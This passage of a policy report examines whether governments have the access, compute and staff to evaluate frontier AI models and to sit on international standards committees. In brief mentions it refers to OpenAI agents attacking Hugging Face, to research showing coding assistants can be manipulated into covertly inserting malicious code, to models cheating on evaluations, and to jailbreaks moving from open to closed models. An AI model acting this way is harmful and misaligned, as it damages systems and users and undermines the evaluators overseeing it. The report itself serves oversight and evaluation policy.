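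Deeper access makes leaks more damaging. A tester who can see enough of a model's internal numbers may be able to reconstruct parts of it, and a list of working attacks would help criminals. Developers could limit this risk by letting outsiders run calculations remotely while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or by bringing them to a secure room at the company, much as the IAEA sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers' employees may leak more than auditors do, because rival companies regularly try to recruit them.

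States without access to closed models can still practise most of these techniques on open-weight ones. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models and then trying the same text on the closed ones. A team that works this way could become very good at fine-tuning and at studying weights. It would be four to seven months behind the closed frontier on hacking, and further behind unreleased models.

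### Access by agreement

No British law obliges developers to hand over unreleased models. The UK AI Security Institute gets them through agreements with companies, which also give it what it calls privileged access to the companies' development approaches.

MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the American institute made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. It signed three new agreements, with Google, Microsoft and xAI, in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the new agreements cover tests before and after release and allow testing in classified settings. Developers frequently supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, and specialists from other agencies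 can take part in the tests. This is close to the access a delegate would want when working on a hacking threshold.

Agreements with developers have provided access quickly, as when UK AISI got Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, but developers can also stop access quickly. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its models. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face earlier that month, so there were decent safety reasons to be careful with hacking tests. Anthropic has since lifted the halt, but the company decided both when to stop and when to resume. A committee due to set a hacking threshold that August might have had to do so without new outside tests of a leading developer's models.

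METR's published work also suggests that outside evaluation depends heavily on developers. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on METR's model evaluations. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models' weights.

### The European power to demand access

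Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the legal power to evaluate a general-purpose model, either to check that it complies with the act when the company's documents do not settle the question, or to investigate risks on a European scale. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to do the work. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

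The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began in August 2026, and it sent requests for information that month. These requests are a sensible first step, but an office can handle them with lawyers and a few people who understand the replies. An Article 92 evaluation requires people who can test the model, and the Commission's AI Office would have to employ or contract them.

The act also seems a weak basis for demanding access to a model that a developer uses only internally, because it mainly covers models that companies place on the European market. UK AISI has often had access to models before release without any legal power to demand it. A developer that chooses to cooperate may also explain things that officials would not have known to ask about.

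A government is probably best placed if it has both voluntary help from developers and legal powers to require access. The legal powers would matter most if a developer withdrew, or if it helped less once a standard was likely to cost it money. At present, companies get credit for letting UK AISI find faults in their models. If each fault could delay a release, they would have more reason to limit what testers see.

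### What came of the September 2026 pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and asked other developers to do the same. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it. Both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for independent outside assessment.

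Anthropic has mostly kept its promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can complain about them in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have much less access and independence. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

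OpenAI's version, announced in November, is more limited:

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Length of stay | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, with six people | OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to freely |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI decides requests for more access, and Transluce may not publish results on models used only internally |
| METR | Not announced | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
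| Goodfire | Not announced | The main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is the best source on whether OpenAI kept its promise, because it agreed to the terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the laboratory's access is not comparable to an employee's. None of the four teams can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to a safety researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigators before the company fired him, accused it of quietly walking back an "awkward overpromise". He has a grievance, but he knows the arrangements well. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

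The programme is still a big improvement on the black-box tests of 2024. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what evaluators may receive depending on the task, which includes source code, training data and versions of models saved during training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi thinks well of the four firms chosen and of the investigations but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment, which seems right.

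Gyges objects to the whole idea, arguing that METR shares a building with some AI companies' staff, has few people, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. He wrote in September, before Anthropic published its terms. Those terms answer part of his complaint by letting METR publish without a veto, so it could at least tell the public if it found something bad. But Anthropic could still end the arrangement.

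Staffing may turn out to be the harder problem. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI for a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

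None of these evaluators works for a government, so the pledges have not yet added to any state's in-house expertise. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place their own examiners inside large banks. A government could do the same with AI developers if they agreed or the law required it. Using IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year for each specialist, six people at one developer would cost $2.1 million. Teams at all five companies that have agreements with the American institute would cost:

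5 × 6 × $350,000 = $10.5 million a year

That is slightly more than Congress gave the whole institute for the 2026 fiscal year.

### Evidence that a committee cannot see

Suppose one of METR's six people at Anthropic joins a standards committee that is discussing a hacking threshold. She may know more about Claude's dangerous abilities than anyone else outside the company. She thinks the threshold is too high, because an unreleased model scored below it and still broke into most of the test networks. She probably could not describe that model without Anthropic's agreement. She also could not discuss it with most of her METR colleagues, since the team works apart from them, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

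Transluce would face a similar problem at OpenAI. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Transluce can publish only those about released models. A standards committee that takes years to write its standards would care most about unreleased models. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo proves it independently.

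A government's own testers can be just as restricted. Budd notes that under the American executive order of June 2026, the director of the NSA decides when to share classified assessments of models' hacking abilities with developers and researchers. If American developers need the director's permission to see the results, a foreign delegate is unlikely to get them sooner.

Testers can partly make up for secrecy by saying exactly how it affected their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers tests of internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. By contrast, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about an Anthropic risk report, warns that the risk report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including an internal survey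 of how staff use the models. Readers of either document can't check the evidence, but they know how much they are taking on trust.

Committee members could also agree to keep shared information confidential. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have a suitable confidentiality arrangement with it. A frontier AI body could make a similar arrangement a condition of membership, and this might be enough for companies' commercial secrets. It would do little to help members share classified results, and American officials would be very unlikely to send details of an unreleased American model to a committee with Chinese members.

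A more promising approach is to share the test and leave out the secret result. If an American delegate brings the questions, software and scoring rules, other states can run the test on open-weight models and check whether it separates weak models from strong ones. They would then have good reason to trust the method, even if they could not check the figure for one unreleased model. Software that keeps data confidential during testing may eventually help too. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the American institute began working on such methods with OpenMined, a non-profit, in March 2026. Charnock and colleagues think such tools still need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large models.

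### Who owns the computers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) covers 500 AI supercomputers. Companies' share of the machines' total computing power rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, leaving governments and universities with around a fifth. The exact shares are uncertain because the data cover only a minority of the world's AI computing power, but there is little doubt that companies' share rose. The largest machine in the study, xAI's Colossus, had about 200,000 AI chips. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking put its successor, Colossus 2, first among operating AI data centres.

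UK AISI has priority access to national computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. It shares them with other researchers, so that figure is not comparable with its £66 million annual budget. The largest machine in the existing programme, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 chips, less than 3 per cent of Colossus's total. There seems to be no similar published figure for the American institute. The Energy Department, which belongs to the institute's testing taskforce, runs several of the world's fastest public supercomputers, but other scientists also want time on them.

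A closed model runs on computers its developer controls, so a public supercomputer is of little use for testing it. Testers either pay for their usage or get free access from the developer. Governments need their own computers mainly to run open-weight models and do their own research.

Isambard-AI is large enough for much of that work. Take an open-weight model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each. Just holding it takes 1,000 gigabytes of memory, or 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Retraining all of the weights takes around 16 bytes for each one:

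1 trillion × 16 bytes = 16,000 gigabytes, or 200 chips

At $3 per chip-hour, renting 200 chips for a week would cost about $100,000. That is a lot of money for most university departments, but Isambard-AI could do the same work with under 4 per cent of its chips. Cheaper methods adjust only a small set of added weights.

### The cost of one test

Testing a closed model is also affordable, at least if testers do it once. On one of its test sets, which has 68 problems, Epoch AI limits spending to $300 a problem. A model that reached the limit on every problem would cost:

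68 × $300 = $20,400

A single run costs about $20,000, or 0.2 per cent of the $10 million that Congress gave the American institute for the 2026 fiscal year. But people usually test several models, repeat attempts and change the settings. All the attempts on this set cost over $220,000, nearly eleven times as much. That is 2.2 per cent of the institute's appropriation, or roughly the cost of employing one specialist for seven and a half months.

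If the institute had to pay for its first 40 evaluations, they would cost $816,000 at the lower figure, which it could afford. At the higher figure they would cost $8.8 million, which would leave almost nothing for salaries. UK AISI could pay that $8.8 million with about a tenth of its annual budget. The costs of real evaluations vary a great deal, and one that lets an agent work for days on a simulated network could cost more than a set of 68 problems.

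Developers can let testers use their models for free. METR takes no payment from companies but accepts free access and tokens. OpenAI is paying for Transluce's compute. Free use saves public money and lets a small institute run tests it could not otherwise afford, but a developer could limit an unwelcome test by offering less of it. A government that wants its committee members to be able to contradict developers should probably keep enough in its own budget to repeat the most important tests at full price.

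## Academics as committee experts, and their shortage of computing power

A government that cannot match developers' pay can still ask its universities for help. A professor already has a salary and may have tenure, which makes her hard to dismiss for an unwelcome opinion. In a state without an AI safety institute, she may be the only independent expert available. Academics have little computing power, but most committee work does not need much, which weakens the usual objection that they cannot understand frontier models without more.

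### How large the shortage is

University laboratories used to build many of the field's largest models. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) studied 650 notable models in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. Of those in the top quarter for compute among models of their time, academic laboratories made around 65 per cent in the early 2010s and only about 10 per cent in the early 2020s.

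The same researchers compared the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's largest. Teams with members from industry used hardware five times as powerful as other teams' hardware. Lack of money is one reason for the gap. Another is that large clusters need full-time engineers, and university departments seldom employ them.

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, asked 50 academics at 35 institutions how much computing power they could use for an experiment. The typical answer was four AI chips for a few days, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so academics unhappy with their access to computing power may have been more likely to reply.

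Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the same number by a different method in a larger study, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. They collected 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 and surveyed 229 first authors. The median for accepted papers was four chips. That may be a little low, because only about one paper in six gave a number, and for 65 of the 140 papers that could be compared, the author reported more chips in the survey than in the paper.

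Even twice as many chips would make little difference at frontier scale. Suppose a training run used all 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus for 100 days. Four similar chips would need:

200,000 × 100 ÷ 4 = 5 million days, or about 13,700 years

The best-equipped universities have far more than four chips. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026) reports that Harvard's main AI cluster has roughly 1,100, which would need about 50 years for the same run. Mint's *India's universities face GPU crunch as AI research drives demand* reports that Cochin University in India has only 24 and charges researchers from other institutions to use them.

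Recent evidence on the computing power individual academics can use is scarcer. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reviewed the subject in November and still relied on the 2024 survey of 50 people. It does show that money is becoming more concentrated. Among 57 American computing departments, annual research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while spending at the 25th percentile stayed nearly flat.

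### What governments are paying for

The main American remedy is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which has given academics access to computers, models and data from public agencies and companies since January 2024. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million over five years ($7 million a year) for a centre to run it. The money is for a national portal, training and user support, so it will not add many chips.

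The NSF also plans to spend about $100 million on up to ten regional AI hubs. According to CC Daily's *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (2026), this money is for coordination and training too, and each hub's partners will have to find the computers.

On 8 October 2026 the White House announced a consortium of universities in the American Southeast that will build and share large computers. *U of A Joins Consortium to Power Computing and Research* (Albertson, 2026) lists 15 founding members in ten states and puts their combined investment in AI at about $1 billion. The members had already made that investment, so it does not measure what the consortium will add. The computers are for scientific research in general, so anyone testing AI models on them would presumably compete with people working on food or health care.

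Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers free computing time on Isambard-AI and on Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge. The government has committed £1 billion to make the resource at least 20 times larger by 2030, according to the OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026). DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) describes the largest planned addition, a £750 million supercomputer. Its first phase should open in early 2028 and the full service in the 2029–30 financial year. At the IAEA's fastest pace, a standard proposed in January 2027 could be published by May 2029, so its reviewers might not have the full machine in time.

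Adding computing power does not necessarily give more people access to it. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at America's most research-intensive universities used roughly three-quarters of the time on shared national machines between 2014 and 2023. None of these programmes seems to reserve time for people who review safety standards. Besiroglu and colleagues recommended something close to this in 2024, asking governments to prioritise safety research and the scrutiny of large models, work that companies may neglect.

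### What academics can do with four chips

Academics have too little computing power to train a frontier model, so few of them learn what goes wrong in the largest runs. They also can't repeat many of the developers' experiments, so mistakes can last for years. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 model from OpenAI that links images to text. Researchers at first credited too much of its success to one part of the training method. The mistake lasted three years, long enough for a committee to write a whole standard, before more careful experiments corrected it.

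Most academics now do research that needs less computing power. Of the papers Hao and colleagues studied, 49 per cent were about running finished models, 36 per cent about adapting them, and only 13 per cent about initial training. This suits a committee fairly well, since a standard on testing is also about finished models.

Useful work also comes from outside the famous universities. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a project at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette which found that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code while the output looked normal. Someone from that team could tell a committee whether a draft standard's test for coding assistants would catch the attack.

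The table lists some of the work a committee might need and the computing it takes. The chip counts for open-weight models assume a model with a trillion weights and chips with 80 gigabytes of memory.

| Work for a committee | Computing needed | Could an academic with four chips do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Check the statistics behind a threshold | A laptop | Yes |
| Look for loopholes in a draft's scoring rules | None | Yes |
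| Design a test and try it on small open-weight models | One to four chips | Yes |
| Run the test on a very large open-weight model | About 16 chips | Only on a shared cluster |
| Retrain all of that model's weights | About 200 chips | Only with a large public allocation |
| Repeat a frontier training run | Tens of thousands of chips or more | No |

The fourth row is where a little public money would help most. A machine with eight chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, too little for a trillion weights at one byte each, so the academic needs two machines working together. In the 2024 survey, 41 per cent said their institution's cluster could not do this. Renting the chips for a week at $3 an hour each would cost:

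16 chips × 168 hours × $3 = about $8,000

Any government that wanted a professor's opinion on a draft standard could afford the computing power to study open models. Closed models are harder to study because the professor would need money for usage fees and, for unreleased models, the developer's permission.

Theory and risk analysis need even less computing power. An academic can work out on paper how many attempts an attacker would need, or whether a safety case supports its conclusion.

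An academic would be less reliable on elicitation or on how the newest models cheat, unless she had tested them herself. Academic projects are also slow for the field. The median project in Hao and colleagues' survey took 123 days, quick enough for an IAEA-style standard but too slow for a group that revises numerical thresholds every few months. A state with both kinds of expert should probably ask the academic to design the test and the institute's staff to run it on the newest models.

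### Academics who already do this work

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the best evidence that academics can write rules for frontier AI. In September 2024 the European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 specialists, most of them from universities, to chair or vice-chair four working groups. It chose them for their expertise and their independence from developers, and also considered gender and nationality. Outside consultants helped the AI Office organise the work, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part.

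The chairs kept their other jobs and still produced a final text in just over nine months, a third of the minimum time the IAEA needs for a Safety Guide. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The chairs were filling in the details of a law that the EU had already passed, an advantage that an international committee would lack.

The International AI Safety Report shows that academics can gather evidence. Governments commissioned it after the first AI safety summit in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs it. About 100 experts contribute to each edition. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. UK AISI provides the secretariat. An edition takes most of a year, which was too slow for a field changing so quickly, so in 2025 the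 writers began to publish shorter updates. The report makes no policy recommendations, though, so its writers have not had to agree on a threshold or defend one to a government.

The AI Act's scientific panel is the closest of the three to a standing committee. It has 60 members, mostly academics, who advise the AI Office and national authorities on evaluation methods and on which models pose systemic risks. They can also alert the AI Office to a new danger. In its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), the European Commission asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience and proven expertise in at least one of eight fields. These fields overlap heavily with the nine subjects a frontier AI committee would need. Members serve for two years as individuals and do not represent their countries.

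The call does not set the number of hours members must work. Members should attend meetings "systematically", comment on documents and help with preparation. The Commission pays only when it appoints someone to write or contribute to work the AI Office has requested. Staff from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, support the panel.

The European Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026 and says that by 9 October it had convened a special meeting on models escaping control, whether people can still monitor them, and AI that improves itself. The panel can therefore meet quickly, but it is too early to tell whether its advice changes what the AI Office does.

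The panel's 60 seats were filled with qualified people, which suggests that the supply of academics is reasonably large, but the same people are chosen repeatedly. Bengio led one of the code's working groups, sits on the panel and chairs the safety report. Three more of the code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald, are also on the panel. Five of the 60 are current or former members of a single Cambridge research centre, according to the University of Cambridge. An international committee would compete with all three bodies for these people's time.

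Academics would fit most easily on an ICAO-style commission. On an IAEA-style committee, where members speak for their governments, a professor might be more useful as an adviser to the official who holds the seat.

### Grants, free computing and future jobs

The panel's independence rules are stricter about jobs than about grants. A member cannot be an employee of an AI provider or have a contract with one, when she applies or during her term. This excludes a professor who spends one day a week at Google. A professor whose laboratory receives a Google grant only has to declare it, along with any other support from interested organisations in the past five years. She must also declare support to her research institution and non-monetary gifts, which would include free computing. The Commission publishes members' declarations.

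The call does not specify whether a contract between a member's employer and a developer counts as the member's own. The question arises for Marius Hobbhahn, a panel member who co-founded Apollo Research, which has since agreed to work inside OpenAI as an outside evaluator. It would also arise for a professor whose university had signed a large research agreement with a developer, even if her own laboratory got nothing from it.

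Most academics probably depend more on public money than on companies. Hao and colleagues could identify the type of funder for about 1,000 papers. Governments helped fund about 85 per cent of these and companies 29 per cent, and some were funded by both. These figures cover only the minority of papers that name a funder, and many of the companies do not train frontier models.

An academic with four chips may value free computing more than cash. NAIRR's private partners include OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to GovExec (2026). WBJB's *Governor Sherrill Launches NJ Supercomputer Initiative to Drive Innovation* (2026) reports that a co-founder of Nvidia and his wife gave $75 million of the roughly $125 million for a New Jersey supercomputer that eight universities will share. A donation to a shared pool is safer than one to a particular laboratory if a public body decides who gets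 the time, because the donor cannot easily punish a critic. A professor who depends on credits directly from OpenAI could lose them after publishing a paper that criticises the company.

Tenure protects a professor's salary, but not the people who do much of the testing. About 60 per cent of the academics who answered Khandelwal and colleagues' survey were PhD students. Most new AI PhDs in North America join companies, so a student may hesitate to embarrass a company she hopes to join, and her supervisor may hesitate on her behalf. That conflict would not appear in a declaration of interests. A committee could reduce the problem by naming only the professor on the comment, though the student would then lose the credit.

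Academics are also freer to publish than many government testers. The Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, but professors could still publish theirs. Academics who sign confidentiality agreements to see unreleased models give up part of that freedom, and the EU panel's members already have a duty of professional secrecy. A committee might therefore want some academics with access to developers' secrets and others without it, who could comment publicly on drafts.

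Academics would also need to be paid for their time. Allen and Taufer argue that time is as scarce as money for academics, who have to teach, publish and apply for grants, which their universities often treat as a sign of excellence. Reviewing a standard does little for a young professor's career. The IAEA planned ten weeks of work for each outside drafter of DS539. Even at IFP's figure of $350,000 a year for a government specialist, that would cost about $67,000, and the university could use the money to hire someone to teach the professor's classes.

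## How unevenly frontier AI expertise is spread across states

A Canadian ministry that wants an independent opinion on a draft standard can ask the University of Montreal. Many governments have no comparable university, and very few have an AI safety institute. Japan has one, the best documented after the British and American institutes, but the Japanese government concluded in April 2026 that it could not yet test AI models on its own.

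### Institutes in nine other states

Recent official figures are scarce. The best source for Japan is the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the country's AI Safety Institute. The South Korean staff numbers come from The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*, and the Canadian budget comes from the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The budgets for Singapore and Australia are less reliable because they come from Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute* and Longterm Wiki's *Australian AI Safety Institute*.

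| State | Staff | Budget | Host body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 31, some with other jobs (April 2026) | ¥8.8 billion in extra money for fiscal 2025 | IPA, a government technology agency |
| South Korea | 8 at launch (November 2024), about 30 planned | Unknown | ETRI, a state research institute |
| Singapore | Unknown | S$10 million a year (unofficial) | Nanyang Technological University |
| Canada | Unknown | C$50 million over five years (from 2024) | Federal innovation department |
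| France | Unknown | Unknown | Defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry |
| India | Unknown | Unknown | IndiaAI Mission, in the electronics and IT ministry |
| Australia | Unknown | A$29.9 million (unofficial, 2025–26) | Industry department |
| Kenya | Unknown | Unknown | No separate institute confirmed |
| China | Unknown | Unknown | A network of research bodies, not one institute |

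The staff figures count all employees, so the number of technical specialists is lower. Wikipedia also lists the South Korean institute's budget as 10 to 20 million won a year, or $15,000 at most, which cannot be right for an institute that was meant to employ 30 people.

Canada's C$50 million works out to C$10 million a year, or about US$7 million. That would pay for about 20 people at IFP's estimate of US$350,000 for each American specialist. The real number is probably lower because, according to The Logic, some of the money goes to outside researchers through CIFAR, a research organisation. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers, gave the same C$50 million figure in 2026. An opinion column, QOSHE's *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026), called for up to A$100 million a year for Australia's institute, more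 than three times its entire reported budget.

South Korea hoped to open its AI safety institute with ten ETRI staff, plus secondees, and to add about 20 people after 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. The institute opened with eight. *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the institute's director expected much more money for testing in 2026. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Career* lists skills that include attacking models' safeguards, developing software for nuclear systems, and discussing technical subjects in English, a combination that would serve a committee member very well.

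### What Japan's 31 staff could do

Japan has the world's fourth or fifth largest economy and set up its AI safety institute in February 2024, three months after Britain. From outside, the institute looked fairly capable. It had published guides to evaluating AI systems and to red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It also had a cooperation agreement with Anthropic and led joint testing in the international network of AI safety institutes.

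Japan's Cabinet Office judged that the country's AI institute had too few people and too little money to build its own evaluation tools or run evaluations, so it mostly produced guides for companies. The AI institute supplied other countries with Japanese-language safety data under its own name, but a national research institute had made the data. It also published an automatic testing tool as its own that NEC and other contractors had built. Nobody at the AI institute was checking models for hidden backdoors.

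The Cabinet Office was making the case for a bigger institute, so it had reason to stress the weaknesses. But the facts it gave are specific, and they show how poorly a state's published work can reflect its in-house expertise. In early 2026 a Japanese delegate could have taken part in a committee, but to judge a draft she would have had to ask the national research institutes, much as Germany's environment ministry asks GRS. The Cabinet Office admitted that the AI institute did not direct the research institutes' work.

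Japan is trying to build more expertise by expanding its AI Safety Institute. The institute's extra ¥8.8 billion is about 23 times the ¥380 million it got in the previous year's supplementary budget. The plan calls for 60 staff in the 2026 fiscal year and 100 by 2028, and the prime minister has asked for 200. The government wanted ministries to lend 13 officials for one to two years, but only three of those posts were for AI security and national defence, and the rest were mainly for administration and guidelines. The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer of an insurance company (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026).

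### Which states have a frontier developer

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Frontier developer and an institute or counterpart | United States, China |
| Institute but no frontier developer of its own | Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, France, India, Australia |
| Neither, as far as can be confirmed | Kenya and most other states |

Some of these placings are debatable. Chinese models have usually trailed the best American ones, so a strict definition of the frontier might leave the United States alone in the first row. France has Mistral, which trains general-purpose models but not the most capable ones. Google DeepMind is based in London, so British officials can easily meet frontier researchers, but an American company owns the lab. South Korea would like to move up, and the vice-chair of its national AI committee said in The Financial News' *The key task for becoming a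 Top 3 in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the aim was to foster companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

Kenya, eight other states and the EU belong to the international network, but Kenya's membership does not show that it has a team of testers. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposed building on Kenya's involvement to create one institute for the continent. China and India are not members of the network.

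The broadest comparison of states comes from the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The conference is a Chinese-led organisation, and the report's writers all work at Chinese institutions, though a Cambridge researcher co-led the programme behind it. They used public information up to the end of August 2026 to assess 24 countries on 22 indicators:

| What the country has in "relatively stable" form | Countries out of 24 |
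|---|---|
| Ability to set and update standards | 16 |
| Participation in international bodies and shared evaluation methods | 14 |
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 |
| Red teaming, system tests and safety audits | 9 at most |
| Incident reporting | 6 |
| Control over how developers and users deploy models | 5 |

More countries can set AI standards than can test the systems those standards cover. The study partly attributes the shortage of red teaming to its need for specialist teams and sustained funding. Poorer countries were weaker overall, but the sample included only three from the World Bank's two lower income groups, too few to generalize about the others in those groups. The ratings also rely on what governments publish. A rater who saw only the Japanese institute's guides, for example, would probably have judged it more capable than the Cabinet Office did.

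### How many people the seats need

The IAEA's pattern gives each state a member and an alternate on each of five committees. Suppose each pair also has two supporting experts at home. That is an assumption, since the IAEA sets no such number. Each state then needs:

5 committees × (1 member + 1 alternate + 2 supporting experts) = 20 people

The IAEA's transport committee had 62 states on its list in November 2025. With 4 people per state, one committee of that size would need 248 people. If as many states filled each of the IAEA's five committees, they would need 1,240, though a frontier AI body might not need that many committees.

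| Supporting experts for each pair | One committee, 62 states | Five committees, 62 states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 124 | 620 |
| Two | 248 | 1,240 |
| Five | 434 | 2,170 |

Two supporting experts is close to the minimum for a state that wants to judge a whole draft. Few people know more than two or three of the nine or so subjects a frontier AI committee would deal with. Four people could cover 8 to 12 subjects if their knowledge never overlapped, but it would overlap, so they would cover fewer.

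Real committees operate with fewer than two people per state. The 62 states on the transport committee's list named about 97 people, including alternates and corresponding members, whereas two each would have made 124.

If members only need to take part, states could probably find 248 people easily. Most governments employ someone who works on AI policy, and 42 states sent delegations to the ITU's security standards meeting in June 2026.

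Finding 248 people who can judge a draft is much harder. The institutes with a known or planned headcount have roughly 200 people between them: over 100 technical staff in Britain, about 40 in the United States, 31 in Japan and 30 in South Korea. All of them work for four states, which would need only 16 people for a single committee, so the other 58 states would still have to find 232. The World Internet Conference's figure for red teaming suggests that at most nine states could each supply four capable judges, which would fill 36 of the 248 places, or about 15 per cent. Some states outside the conference's sample of 24 may also have testers, and universities would add more people, especially for statistics.

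Writing a standard takes far fewer experts. The IAEA planned for no more than six outside experts to draft its reactor licensing guide, and one state with a good institute could supply them all. South Korea has shown that a state does not need a frontier developer to lead work on a technical standard. ETRI says that Korean researchers led the work on ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an international standard on testing AI systems, for over five years. That standard is an overview of testing, though, so its writers did not have to decide what test result should stop a company from releasing a model.

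The world may already have enough people to write a frontier AI standard, and probably has enough to attend the meetings. The largest shortage is of people who can judge the draft on behalf of their states.

### Who drafts, who comments and who follows

States with test results have a large advantage in committee meetings. Any delegate can object to a proposed threshold, but one who has run the test on 30 models can also say what a different threshold would do. Her colleagues can produce new wording overnight, and other members will often be grateful for the draft and have little time to write their own.

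The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a similar division of labour. Of the 14 people it names in its secretariat, nine are from UK AISI and five are from Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Advisers nominated by governments comment on drafts. The secretariat does not decide the report's conclusions, but the people named as coordinating the work all came from institutions in two countries.

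A state without testers can still make useful comments on a draft standard, although officials who have never tested a model are unlikely to challenge the main number in the draft. Its officials can point out that a definition conflicts with national law, or that a reporting deadline is too short for a small company. They may also know about languages and uses that the drafters have overlooked. The Korea AI Safety Institute has worked on multilingual tests for attempts to get round a model's restrictions. A draft based only on English prompts could miss a model that refuses a request in English but answers it in Korean.

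On that question many of them would follow an ally. This is often sensible, since a small state that trusts British testers may do better by copying Britain's position than by guessing. It does mean that the committee has fewer independent opinions than votes. Suppose ten delegates each have a 20 per cent chance of noticing a certain fault. If they check the draft separately, the chance that at least one notices is:

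1 − 0.8¹⁰ = about 89 per cent

If nine of them simply follow the tenth, it is 20 per cent. The minutes would show ten states in favour either way.

Smaller institutes already depend on larger ones for some of their work. In January 2026 the South Korean institute hosted a four-day exchange, convened by the US State Department, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. The institute said it would continue to work closely with the department and American national laboratories. Such exchanges give South Korea knowledge it could not easily get elsewhere, but they also make the two countries' delegations more likely to make the same mistakes. The South Korean institute also planned to deepen its partnership with Scale AI, which built the DualChem test with the American institute. If both delegations used Scale's questions, an error in those questions would mislead both.

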